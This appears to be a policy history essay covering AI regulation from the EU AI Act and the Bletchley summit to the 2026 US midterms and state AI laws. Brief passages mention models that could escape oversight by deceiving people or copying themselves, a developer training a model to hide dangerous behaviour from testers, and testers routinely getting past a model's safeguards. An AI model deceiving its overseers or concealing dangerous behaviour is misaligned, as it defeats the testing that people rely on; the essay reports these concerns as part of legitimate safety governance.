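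The Parliament also changed what the rules targeted. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) credits it with first bringing "foundation models", large models that others adapt for many purposes, into the legislative debate. Two committees approved the amendments in May by 84 votes to 7, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement named GPT as an example of what the amendments covered. The full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

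The rules nearly collapsed in November 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Germany, France and Italy had rejected binding requirements for foundation models and proposed that developers regulate themselves. ChatGPT could still have faced rules as an application, but GPT-4, the model underneath it, would have been exempt. France and Germany each had a national company to protect. France's was Mistral, founded only that April, in the middle of the investment boom. ChatGPT had thus strengthened the case for regulating foundation models while helping to create a new lobby against it.

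Negotiators settled the matter on 9 December with two levels of duties, the stricter one for models with systemic risk. A model falls into that group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and training one that large cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The American threshold is ten times higher. By outside estimates, GPT-4, which had caused much of the alarm, fell between the two, so only the European threshold covered it.

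The EU can also enforce its law. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* gives 1 August 2024 as the date the law came into force. The duties on general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. From then on, it could demand information, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Uuk describes a long wait for those powers, but Biden's order contained nothing comparable.

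### Which measures the releases caused

The measures fall into three groups, though two of them contain parts that belong elsewhere.

| Measure | What existed before ChatGPT | Likely effect of the releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Act as a whole | Full proposal from April 2021 | Already under way, perhaps delayed |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | A Council text that deferred the details | Sped up and made stronger |
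| Executive Order 14110 | The White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" | Sped up, with reporting duties probably new |
| A federal agency | A 2022 bill for a digital commission | Revived, without becoming law |
| The May 2023 Senate hearing and Schumer's forums | No direct equivalent | Begun |
| The voluntary commitments | No direct equivalent | Begun |

The evidence is strongest for the European rules, because drafts from before and after ChatGPT's release survive and people involved explained the changes at the time. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) says that ChatGPT "caught European policymakers off-guard". This is true of the Commission's 2021 draft but overstated for the Council, which had already been working on general-purpose AI for a year. Without ChatGPT, the final law would probably still have mentioned such systems, but with lighter duties that officials would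 fill in later.

If OpenAI had launched ChatGPT exactly a year later, negotiators would have had only nine days to rewrite the EU's AI Act before reaching their deal. The AI releases may also have slowed the Act, since the Parliament postponed its committee vote several times in early 2023 while members argued about what to include.

The American order has no earlier draft to compare it with. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told AP that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard cloned voices, which suggests that demonstrations affected him as they had affected Blumenthal. Yet the administration already treated large-scale computing as a security matter in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Officials willing to restrict chip exports might have asked American companies about their largest training runs anyway, though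 probably later.

The evidence that the releases led to the Senate hearing is Hawley's statement that it could not have happened a year earlier. But Welch reminded his colleagues that he and Michael Bennet had proposed a digital commission in 2022, so the idea of a new agency did not come from the chatbots or from Altman. The voluntary commitments have the clearest link to the releases, because the White House negotiated them with companies whose products had just become famous and limited them to models more powerful than those products.

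### Did companies invite rules in order to shape them?

Durbin told the witnesses in May that he could not recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them. One explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to supervise it. Marcus warned the senators that burdensome rules might "keep out the little players" and achieve nothing else. Hawley thought that industries normally captured American agencies, and proposed letting people who had been harmed sue AI companies instead.

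Altman's proposal gives this theory some support. OpenAI could have afforded a licence for the most capable models, but the requirement would have seriously hindered anyone trying to catch up with it. Altman wanted licences only for future systems, so OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4. The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* records that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also called for a new agency and licences. IBM, which sold AI mainly to other businesses, preferred rules on particular uses, some of which would have applied to its customers.

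On the other hand, Altman told Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that startups and open-source developers should face lighter rules. He also agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by removing its licence. A firm interested only in shutting out competitors would have had little reason to agree to that. Montgomery said that IBM had been asking for precision regulation for years, so its position was not a response to the publicity around ChatGPT. The two companies also contradicted each other in front of the senators, which is evidence against a joint plan.

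Companies' responses to an actual draft are more revealing than their testimony. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken the AI Act, and had argued in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Parliament's version, though he soon withdrew the remark. Later in the year, Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha fought the rules on foundation models. Bengio may have been right that many people inside the companies wanted regulation, but the companies themselves were far more receptive to the idea of regulation than to specific drafts.

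At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said he had seen industries claim to favour rules and then object to every specific one, but he sensed a genuine willingness in Altman and Montgomery. Congress did not vote on the licence Altman had proposed, so legislators never found out whether Blumenthal was right about him.

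## The AI safety summits from Bletchley onward

In March 2023 the British government saw no need for a new law on AI. That November it hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where it and 27 other countries, including the United States and China, warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The main statement from Paris no longer included the warning, although the government bodies created around the time of the Bletchley summit were still testing models.

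### Why Rishi Sunak changed course

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), published on 29 March, the day newspapers were covering the pause letter, left existing regulators to apply broad principles to AI in their own fields. Computer Weekly reported that ministers thought specific rules for generative AI would be "premature" because they might stifle innovation. In April the government put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models. The New Statesman later pointed out that the government talked more at that stage about growth and "sovereign" capability than about safety. By late May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, believed the March plan was already out of date, according to the Daily Mail's *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI* (2023).

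On 24 May Sunak had met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports, citing two people who knew about the meeting, that after some polite discussion of the economy Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety published that statement six days later, so either the sources merged two conversations or Sunak had heard about it in advance. The joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) does list "existential threats" among the risks discussed at the meeting.

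Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the previous week's warning from "dozens of leading experts", the meeting with the three company heads and the speed of AI development, but not public opinion. Five days later, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak said "I know people are concerned", but his next sentence was about the warnings of AI's pioneers. In October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he quoted the extinction statement and argued that leaders had to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers were worried. He also told the public that extinction was not something to lose sleep over.

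Other officials put more weight on the models. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained its timing to MPs a week after it ended. He said that existing models had surprised their makers, that companies would release models in 2024 costing 10 to 100 times as much to train, and that nobody could predict what those would be able to do (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). On this account, the government worried mainly about models the public had not yet seen.

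Several people could claim to have persuaded Sunak. Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). TIME reported that Clifford, who was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading companies, helped design the taskforce that spring. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the work on the summit, and Ian Hogarth, another technology investor, ran the taskforce. Conservative MPs were also pressing Sunak to host a summit, though the Daily Mail reported that they wanted to put Britain at the forefront of policing AI. Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the AI Act through the European Parliament, thought that Sunak became seriously alarmed only after the pause letter, and that until then "everyone was asleep at the wheel" in Britain.

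James Phillips worked in Downing Street as one of the outsiders recruited by Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser until late 2020. In *Mind games* (2023), Phillips recalled that researchers at AI companies had told his team privately that they were closer to superintelligence than the public knew, and that some were frightened. The British government did not call a summit until six months after ChatGPT's launch, when famous people were giving the same kind of warning about a product that ministers could try. The comparison is loose because the prime minister had also changed, but it suggests that private warnings from experts were not enough to prompt a summit.

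Sunak also had reasons unrelated to AI's dangers. He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and his government was courting AI companies that had begun opening London offices. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes critics who saw the summit as an attempt by an unpopular prime minister to improve his image before an election, and by Britain to gain influence after Brexit. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told the same outlet that Sunak had picked existential risk to avoid duplicating the work of the G7 group of rich democracies.

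The summit therefore came from a small group of experts, company heads and advisers. In *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), the campaign group The Citizens complained that an elite with private interests had undue influence over British strategy. Some of this elite were followers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI. The Ipsos surveys found that Britons were nervous about AI in 2023, and Sunak plainly wanted to reassure them, but there is little sign that he expected to lose votes if he did nothing. *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (Hayward, 2023) linked the change in tone to scientists' apocalyptic warnings and to people panicking about ChatGPT. The panic may have mattered mostly because it drew attention to the scientists' warnings.

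### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak was urging other governments to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, along with models that do not follow human intentions. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

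The Bletchley Declaration also covered bias, privacy and false content, but did not mention extinction. The governments asked countries to consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" rules. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities, but set no deadline or penalty. Clifford told MPs that the declaration was a communiqué and created no formal obligations.

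Only some of the participants joined the agreement on testing. On the second day, ten countries and the EU met nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Clifford described the agreement as a promise by the companies to work with governments on testing their next models before release. He argued that this was becoming urgent. OpenAI had been able to spend six months testing GPT-4 because it had no serious rival, and he expected much stronger commercial pressure to release the next version early.

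The participants' published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is vaguer than Clifford's description. Governments wrote that tests "should" take place before and after release, and that they "plan to" share results and build their own expertise. The companies recognised the importance of collaborating, but made no explicit promise in it to hand over a model. Clifford conceded that any company could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

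China signed the declaration and joined the ministers' discussions on both days, but the British left it out of the session on testing. Clifford said this was because testing involved national security, on which Britain did not cooperate with China, and because Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside. The second reason no longer held by January 2025, when an app from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

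The Bletchley summit had two other results. Sunak turned his taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which could not regulate companies or block them from releasing models. The countries also agreed to a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Sunak had proposed the report on the model of the United Nations' climate panel, and the scientists writing it were to summarise research without recommending policies.

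Nothing agreed at Bletchley was binding, but the Institute for Government judged in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that, two weeks earlier, the package would have looked like the upper end of plausible outcomes. Clifford, who had more reason to be generous, told MPs almost the same thing, and said that in the summer he would have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda. The think tank also warned that British influence on AI might already have peaked. At the summit, the American commerce secretary announced a US safety institute, and Bloomberg, in *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), interpreted the American approach as a refusal to let Britain lead.

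### From catastrophe to opportunity

Clifford told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two meetings as AI safety summits. South Korea mostly kept to that agreement, but France did not.

| Summit | Main text | Who signed | Catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, Britain and China | The main concern about frontier models |
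| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Specific dangers named |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Not mentioned |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries, including the US, Britain and China | Not mentioned |

South Korea and Britain added innovation and inclusion to the agenda at the Seoul summit, but ministers described severe risks more precisely than they had at Bletchley. They named models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer reduced them.

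Companies went further on paper. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) records that sixteen of them made safety commitments at Seoul, this time including a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit setting out which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those limits. That would be caution in the full sense, since keeping the promise might mean giving up a product. But each company set its own limits, and no government could enforce them.

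The French government renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and broadened it to cover jobs, culture, energy use and access to AI in poorer countries. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. In the final statement, governments commended the earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the companies' commitments. They singled out the risk to the integrity of information but did not discuss catastrophic harm or loss of control.

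The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit statement. J. D. Vance, the American vice president, told delegates that he had come to discuss AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and warned them against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. If these reasons are taken at face value, Britain thought the text too weak on serious risks, while the Trump administration disliked the whole approach. British ministers also had an obvious interest in staying close to Washington.

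India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. Secure and trustworthy AI was one of seven themes, alongside economic growth, scientific research, skills and wider access to computing power. American and British officials signed the summit's declaration, which was voluntary and committed them to little. AI companies made new commitments to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These would be a much smaller burden than the promise at Seoul to abandon a model that was too dangerous. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

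Each summit's host chose its theme, and the leaders who had cared most about frontier risks were leaving office. Sunak lost the British election in July 2024, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025. In November 2024 Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak on existential threats, was a guest at Keir Starmer's cabinet meeting, where ministers short of money agreed to the new government's commitment to AI. Successors would have found it harder to redirect the summits so quickly if strong demand from voters had led to them. The larger membership probably also mattered, since many of the countries that joined in Paris and New Delhi had no frontier developers and were more worried about missing out on AI.

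### The institutes and the scientific report

The British institute was well funded but had limited influence over companies. Emran Mian, a senior official, told MPs that it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government had promised to keep funding at that level until the end of the decade. According to TIME, the institute's budget was about ten times that of its American counterpart. It hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by early 2025 it had tested sixteen models. At least three were frontier models that it tested before they went on sale: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

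Officials learned the limits of a voluntary arrangement in the summer of 2023. Sunak had announced that the three leading companies would give "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what that meant. The government asked for the model weights, which would have let its researchers study the models' inner workings as well as their answers. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. TIME reported that officials withdrew the request and admitted privately that it had been a mistake. In November Clifford told MPs, without mentioning the refusal, that the government was not asking for full weights "at this stage" because its tests did not need them.

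The two sides agreed that the testers would access the models through the companies' own computers. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, because some researchers feared that a developer who saw the questions could train a model to hide dangerous behaviour. The testers agreed not to type in classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that they could instead ask for detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus, since a model that could give such advice could also give it about a dangerous virus.

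These tests can reveal dangers but cannot show that a model is safe. Irving said the science was too weak to rule out all risks, and some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies. In a joint test, the British and American institutes found that people could "routinely" get around the safeguards on a version of Claude. The British institute often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them, so outsiders could rarely tell whether its work had changed a release.

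Both institutes then dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work changed less than the new name suggests. Its original plan of November 2023 had four priorities: dangerous uses, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The change mainly cut work on effects on society. Research on loss of control continued, and in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for work on keeping advanced AI under human control. The institute still describes its work as testing leading systems before their release, helping companies make them safer, and informing British and allied governments.

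The American institute changed more. In August 2024 it had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release, and that October Biden gave it a role in national security testing. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It remained the companies' main government contact for voluntary testing, and continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But the administration also told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules and to assess rival countries' AI. That September it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

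Bengio's group published an interim report before Seoul, a full report in January 2025 before Paris, and a second full report in February 2026 before New Delhi. All three cover malicious use and loss of control alongside risks such as job losses, so the scientists kept informing governments about catastrophic risk after those governments had stopped including it in their declarations. Countries nominate experts to advise on the report, and Britain supplies the staff. The scientists are instructed not to recommend policies, which probably helped the report survive, because a government can support it without agreeing to act on it.

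The institutes have lasted for similar reasons. They had budgets and staff, and they gave governments technical knowledge that was useful for defence and industrial policy whether or not voters were thinking about AI. Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models, which would have replaced voluntary access with a legal duty. By January 2025, six months after taking office, it had not introduced a bill in Parliament.

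## Whether public and political pressure lasted to 2026

In June 2026 Americans were as worried about AI as they had been in the summer of 2023, but few ranked it among the country's biggest problems. Yet *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements during that year's campaign against technology companies or data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies use to train and run their models. Public concern about AI, the priority people gave it and its political results did not move together between 2023 and 2026.

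### One step up, then level

After measuring the 14-point jump in 2023, Pew kept asking the same survey question, and McClain and Park report the later results. The table shows the share of each group who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
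| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

The national figure stayed within two points for three years. Pew interviewed 3,488 people in June 2026. If weighting reduced precision as much as in earlier rounds, the margin of error was about 2.5 points, so the small changes in the top row could all be noise.

AI improved greatly over the same period. By 2026, people could buy access to models that worked through long programming jobs GPT-4 could not have managed. If every visible advance had added to public worry, the figures in the top row would have kept rising.

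Part of the explanation may be that Pew's question offers no answer stronger than "more concerned than excited". Someone who was uneasy in 2023 and frightened in 2026 would have given the same answer both times. Opinion on jobs did keep moving. In 2024, 64% of adults told Pew they expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, and in 2026, 71% did. The publicity of 2023 may also have made people who had never thought much about AI take a side for the first time, a shift that could not be repeated.

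Concern also moved in opposite directions in two age groups while the national figure stayed flat. It rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The first group is about a fifth of adults and the second about a quarter, so the changes almost cancelled out.

The rise in concern among young adults, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, is probably real, though the sample is small. If under-30s made up the same share of respondents as in December 2022, Pew surveyed about 300 of them in 2026, and a 13-point change would be roughly three standard errors. People who were too young for the survey in 2023 can't account for the rise either. They made up about a quarter of 18- to 29-year-olds in 2026, and if the others had stayed at 42%, about 94% of the newcomers would have had to be mostly concerned for the group to reach 55%.

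Young adults' answers complicate the finding that using ChatGPT calms people. Most told Pew that they used chatbots, yet the share of under-30s who expected AI to mean fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Young adults were also as likely to think chatbots hurt their own creativity as helped it. The British experiment measured the effect of half an hour with a helpful tool in 2023, but could not measure what happens when employers have the same tool. McClain and Park do not explain why people in their fifties became calmer.

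The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, asked more directly about speed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of the adults polled, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too quickly, though the share was higher among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

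Neither party had much to gain from these opinions. When asked who would handle AI better, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Such distrust may weaken demands for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey and found that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of slowing or banning advanced AI, as were people who saw more risk in it. Still, Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 86% of adults supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, as reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

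### How many voters cared: under 1%, or 56%?

In the weeks around the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, pollsters published very different figures for how much AI mattered to voters, mostly because they asked about it in different ways.

*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks each month what Americans call the country's biggest problem. It has no category for AI, and the nearest is the advancement of computers and technology. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) gives a figure from an NBC poll. EconoTimes reports two surveys that asked people to judge issues one at a time, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports NBC's exit poll.

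| Poll, 2026 | What people were asked | Share naming AI or data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NYT/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding their vote, free choice | Under 0.5% |
| Gallup, monthly from April | The country's most important problem | 1% or less (computers and technology) |
| NBC, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% (data centres) |
| Gallup, October | Importance of data-centre construction to their vote | 30% "extremely important" |
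| AP-NORC, October | Whether AI was among the most important issues in their vote | 35% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether AI and data centres were a factor in their vote | 56% "crucial" or "major" |

People hardly ever choose AI when they have to pick one issue, but a third or more include it when they can call any number of issues important. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% included the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran, so the typical respondent chose several issues, and AI came well behind these four. Calling AI important is even easier in an exit poll, because respondents have already voted.

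An issue's salience is relative to that of other issues, so the first three rows measure it better. Pew Research Center (2026) got a similar result in July when it asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted local candidates to talk about. Twenty-nine per cent named an economic issue, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, health care and Iran were at the top of Gallup's list.

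Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, makes two fair objections. First, three per cent is a lot for an issue that practically nobody would have named in 2024. Second, voters disliked data centres mainly because they expected them to raise electricity prices, so some who answered "cost of living" may have had data centres in mind. But voters who are angry about their electricity bills aren't necessarily worried about what AI models can do.

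In April 2026, few senior congressional staff expected AI to be among voters' top issues in November. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most, and 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, while 6% picked AI or data centres.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins. Localities also voted on 41 data centre measures, most of them bans, moratoriums or zoning restrictions. These are the clearest cases of people voting on anything to do with AI, and opponents of data centres won all but one by Gage's count and all but two by Reason's.

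An effect is harder to find in the races for office. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on their AI records and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election were "boosters". But by the same ratings, Republicans generally favoured data centres and Democrats did not. Because Republicans did very badly that year, most of the losers would have been data centre supporters even if no voter had thought about the subject.

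Other evidence suggests that few voters switched parties over the issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most self-identified Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area, yet still voted mainly for Republican candidates. They were concerned about data centres but gave the issue little weight when voting. Reason reports that Democrats who led with data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. It suggests that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats less to campaign on. Democrats in difficult seats may also have been more willing to try this message, so the comparison doesn't show that the message lost them votes.

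The argument was prominent in some states. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes an Ohio advertisement that called Senator Jon Husted, who went on to lose, the "face of data centers". In South Carolina, the Democratic challenger called the Republican senator "Data Center Darline" and won. The senator had received $4.5 million from the AI industry, according to Newsweek. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that her seat was the industry groups' largest bet of the general election.

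These groups were super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They aimed to block state AI rules and punish the legislators behind them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The largest network received money from the founders of the venture capital firm a16z and from OpenAI's president. But by Gage's figures, the industry's side spent $27.9 million, while groups campaigning for AI safety or against the industry spent $44.4 million. In 2023 the pause campaign could not penalise anyone who ignored it. Three years later its successors had money to use against politicians, though the Democratic landslide makes it difficult to say what effect their spending had.

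*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) calls a similar conclusion uncontroversial. The election could still create pressure, because politicians respond to what they believe voters punished. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win, and a nervous legislator may take that explanation more seriously than the NYT/Siena poll.

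Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data-centre capacity. If that happened, voters worried about electricity and land would force AI companies to give up more than the pause letter did. Companies might also build elsewhere.

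### Reversals and new laws

Well before the election, legislators and governors had been undoing some of the measures of 2023 and adding others.

| Measure | What happened | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | No longer in force |
| California's SB 1047 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Never became law |
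| A federal bar on state AI laws | The Senate removed it from a budget bill, 99 to 1, in July 2025 | Not enacted |
| California's SB 53 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
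| Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on new AI data centres | He called for a national moratorium in December 2025 | Not enacted |

The revocation of Biden's order shows that public concern about AI can have little political effect when few voters treat the issue as a priority. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order. About half of Americans told Pew that year that they were more concerned than excited about AI, but Trump still won. He revoked the order on his first day in office, which ended the requirement to report large training runs after less than fifteen months.

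SB 1047 would have required more of developers than the order did. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire independent auditors, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models even if they weren't used for anything risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

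Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. It does not require audits or let the state stop a release. New York's similar RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Hochul had it amended to resemble California's law more closely before it took effect. Illinois then brought back the independent audits that Newsom had rejected. These laws count as caution because they are binding, though a developer with a safety team was already doing much of what they require.

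The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a provision that would have withheld federal broadband money from states that enforced their own AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, who had tried ChatGPT before the May 2023 hearing, led the effort after a compromise fell apart, arguing that the provision would leave children and musicians unprotected. Many Republicans disliked it because it took power from the states. Ted Cruz, its main supporter, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The vote did not amount to broad support for regulation, since the senators had agreed only that states could continue to legislate. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he asked Congress to leave child-safety laws alone.

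Most of the state legislation came before the surge in public attention. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025 and California's in September, when data centres were still, in Reason's words, "a practical non-issue". Like the Bletchley summit, the bills were the work of a fairly small number of experts, campaigners and committed legislators, while the public was sympathetic but paid little attention.

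Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models by December 2026. Hashim expects one in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. That would go further than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties. By his count, the Democrats might need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. They would also need Trump's signature. Hashim argues that defeat will make Trump more willing to sign, but this is a guess.

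### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand than in its pause letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The pause letter had set its limit at GPT-4, an existing model, whereas the new limit was a system nobody had built. Companies could therefore continue their current work while people disagreed about how close they were to superintelligence.

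The signatories were an unusual mix. They included Bengio, who had also signed the pause letter; Hinton, who had refused to support a pause; Prince Harry; Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon; and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year, compared with about 30,000 for the pause letter by September 2023. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the extinction statement, but they did not endorse this ban, which covered technology their companies were trying to build.

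The institute published a poll alongside the statement in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. A year later, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to a study reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). In 2023, the Sentience Institute had already found 63% in favour of banning AI smarter than humans. The wording of the questions varies too much to establish a trend, but there is no sign that three years of AI progress enlarged this majority. Congress has not turned the demand into law.

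### Jobs, electricity bills and children

The demands that gained the most ground after 2023 concerned harms that affect people more directly. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that the share of workers afraid that technology would make their own jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. This fear predates 2023, since job losses were already among the main reasons people gave Pew for their worry in 2021.

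Opposition to data centres is newer. Brookings describes the public as moving from cautious optimism about them to outright opposition. In May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their own community, and in September Quinnipiac put opposition at 72%. Unlike a training run, a data centre is something people can see from the road, discuss at a zoning meeting and notice on their electricity bill.

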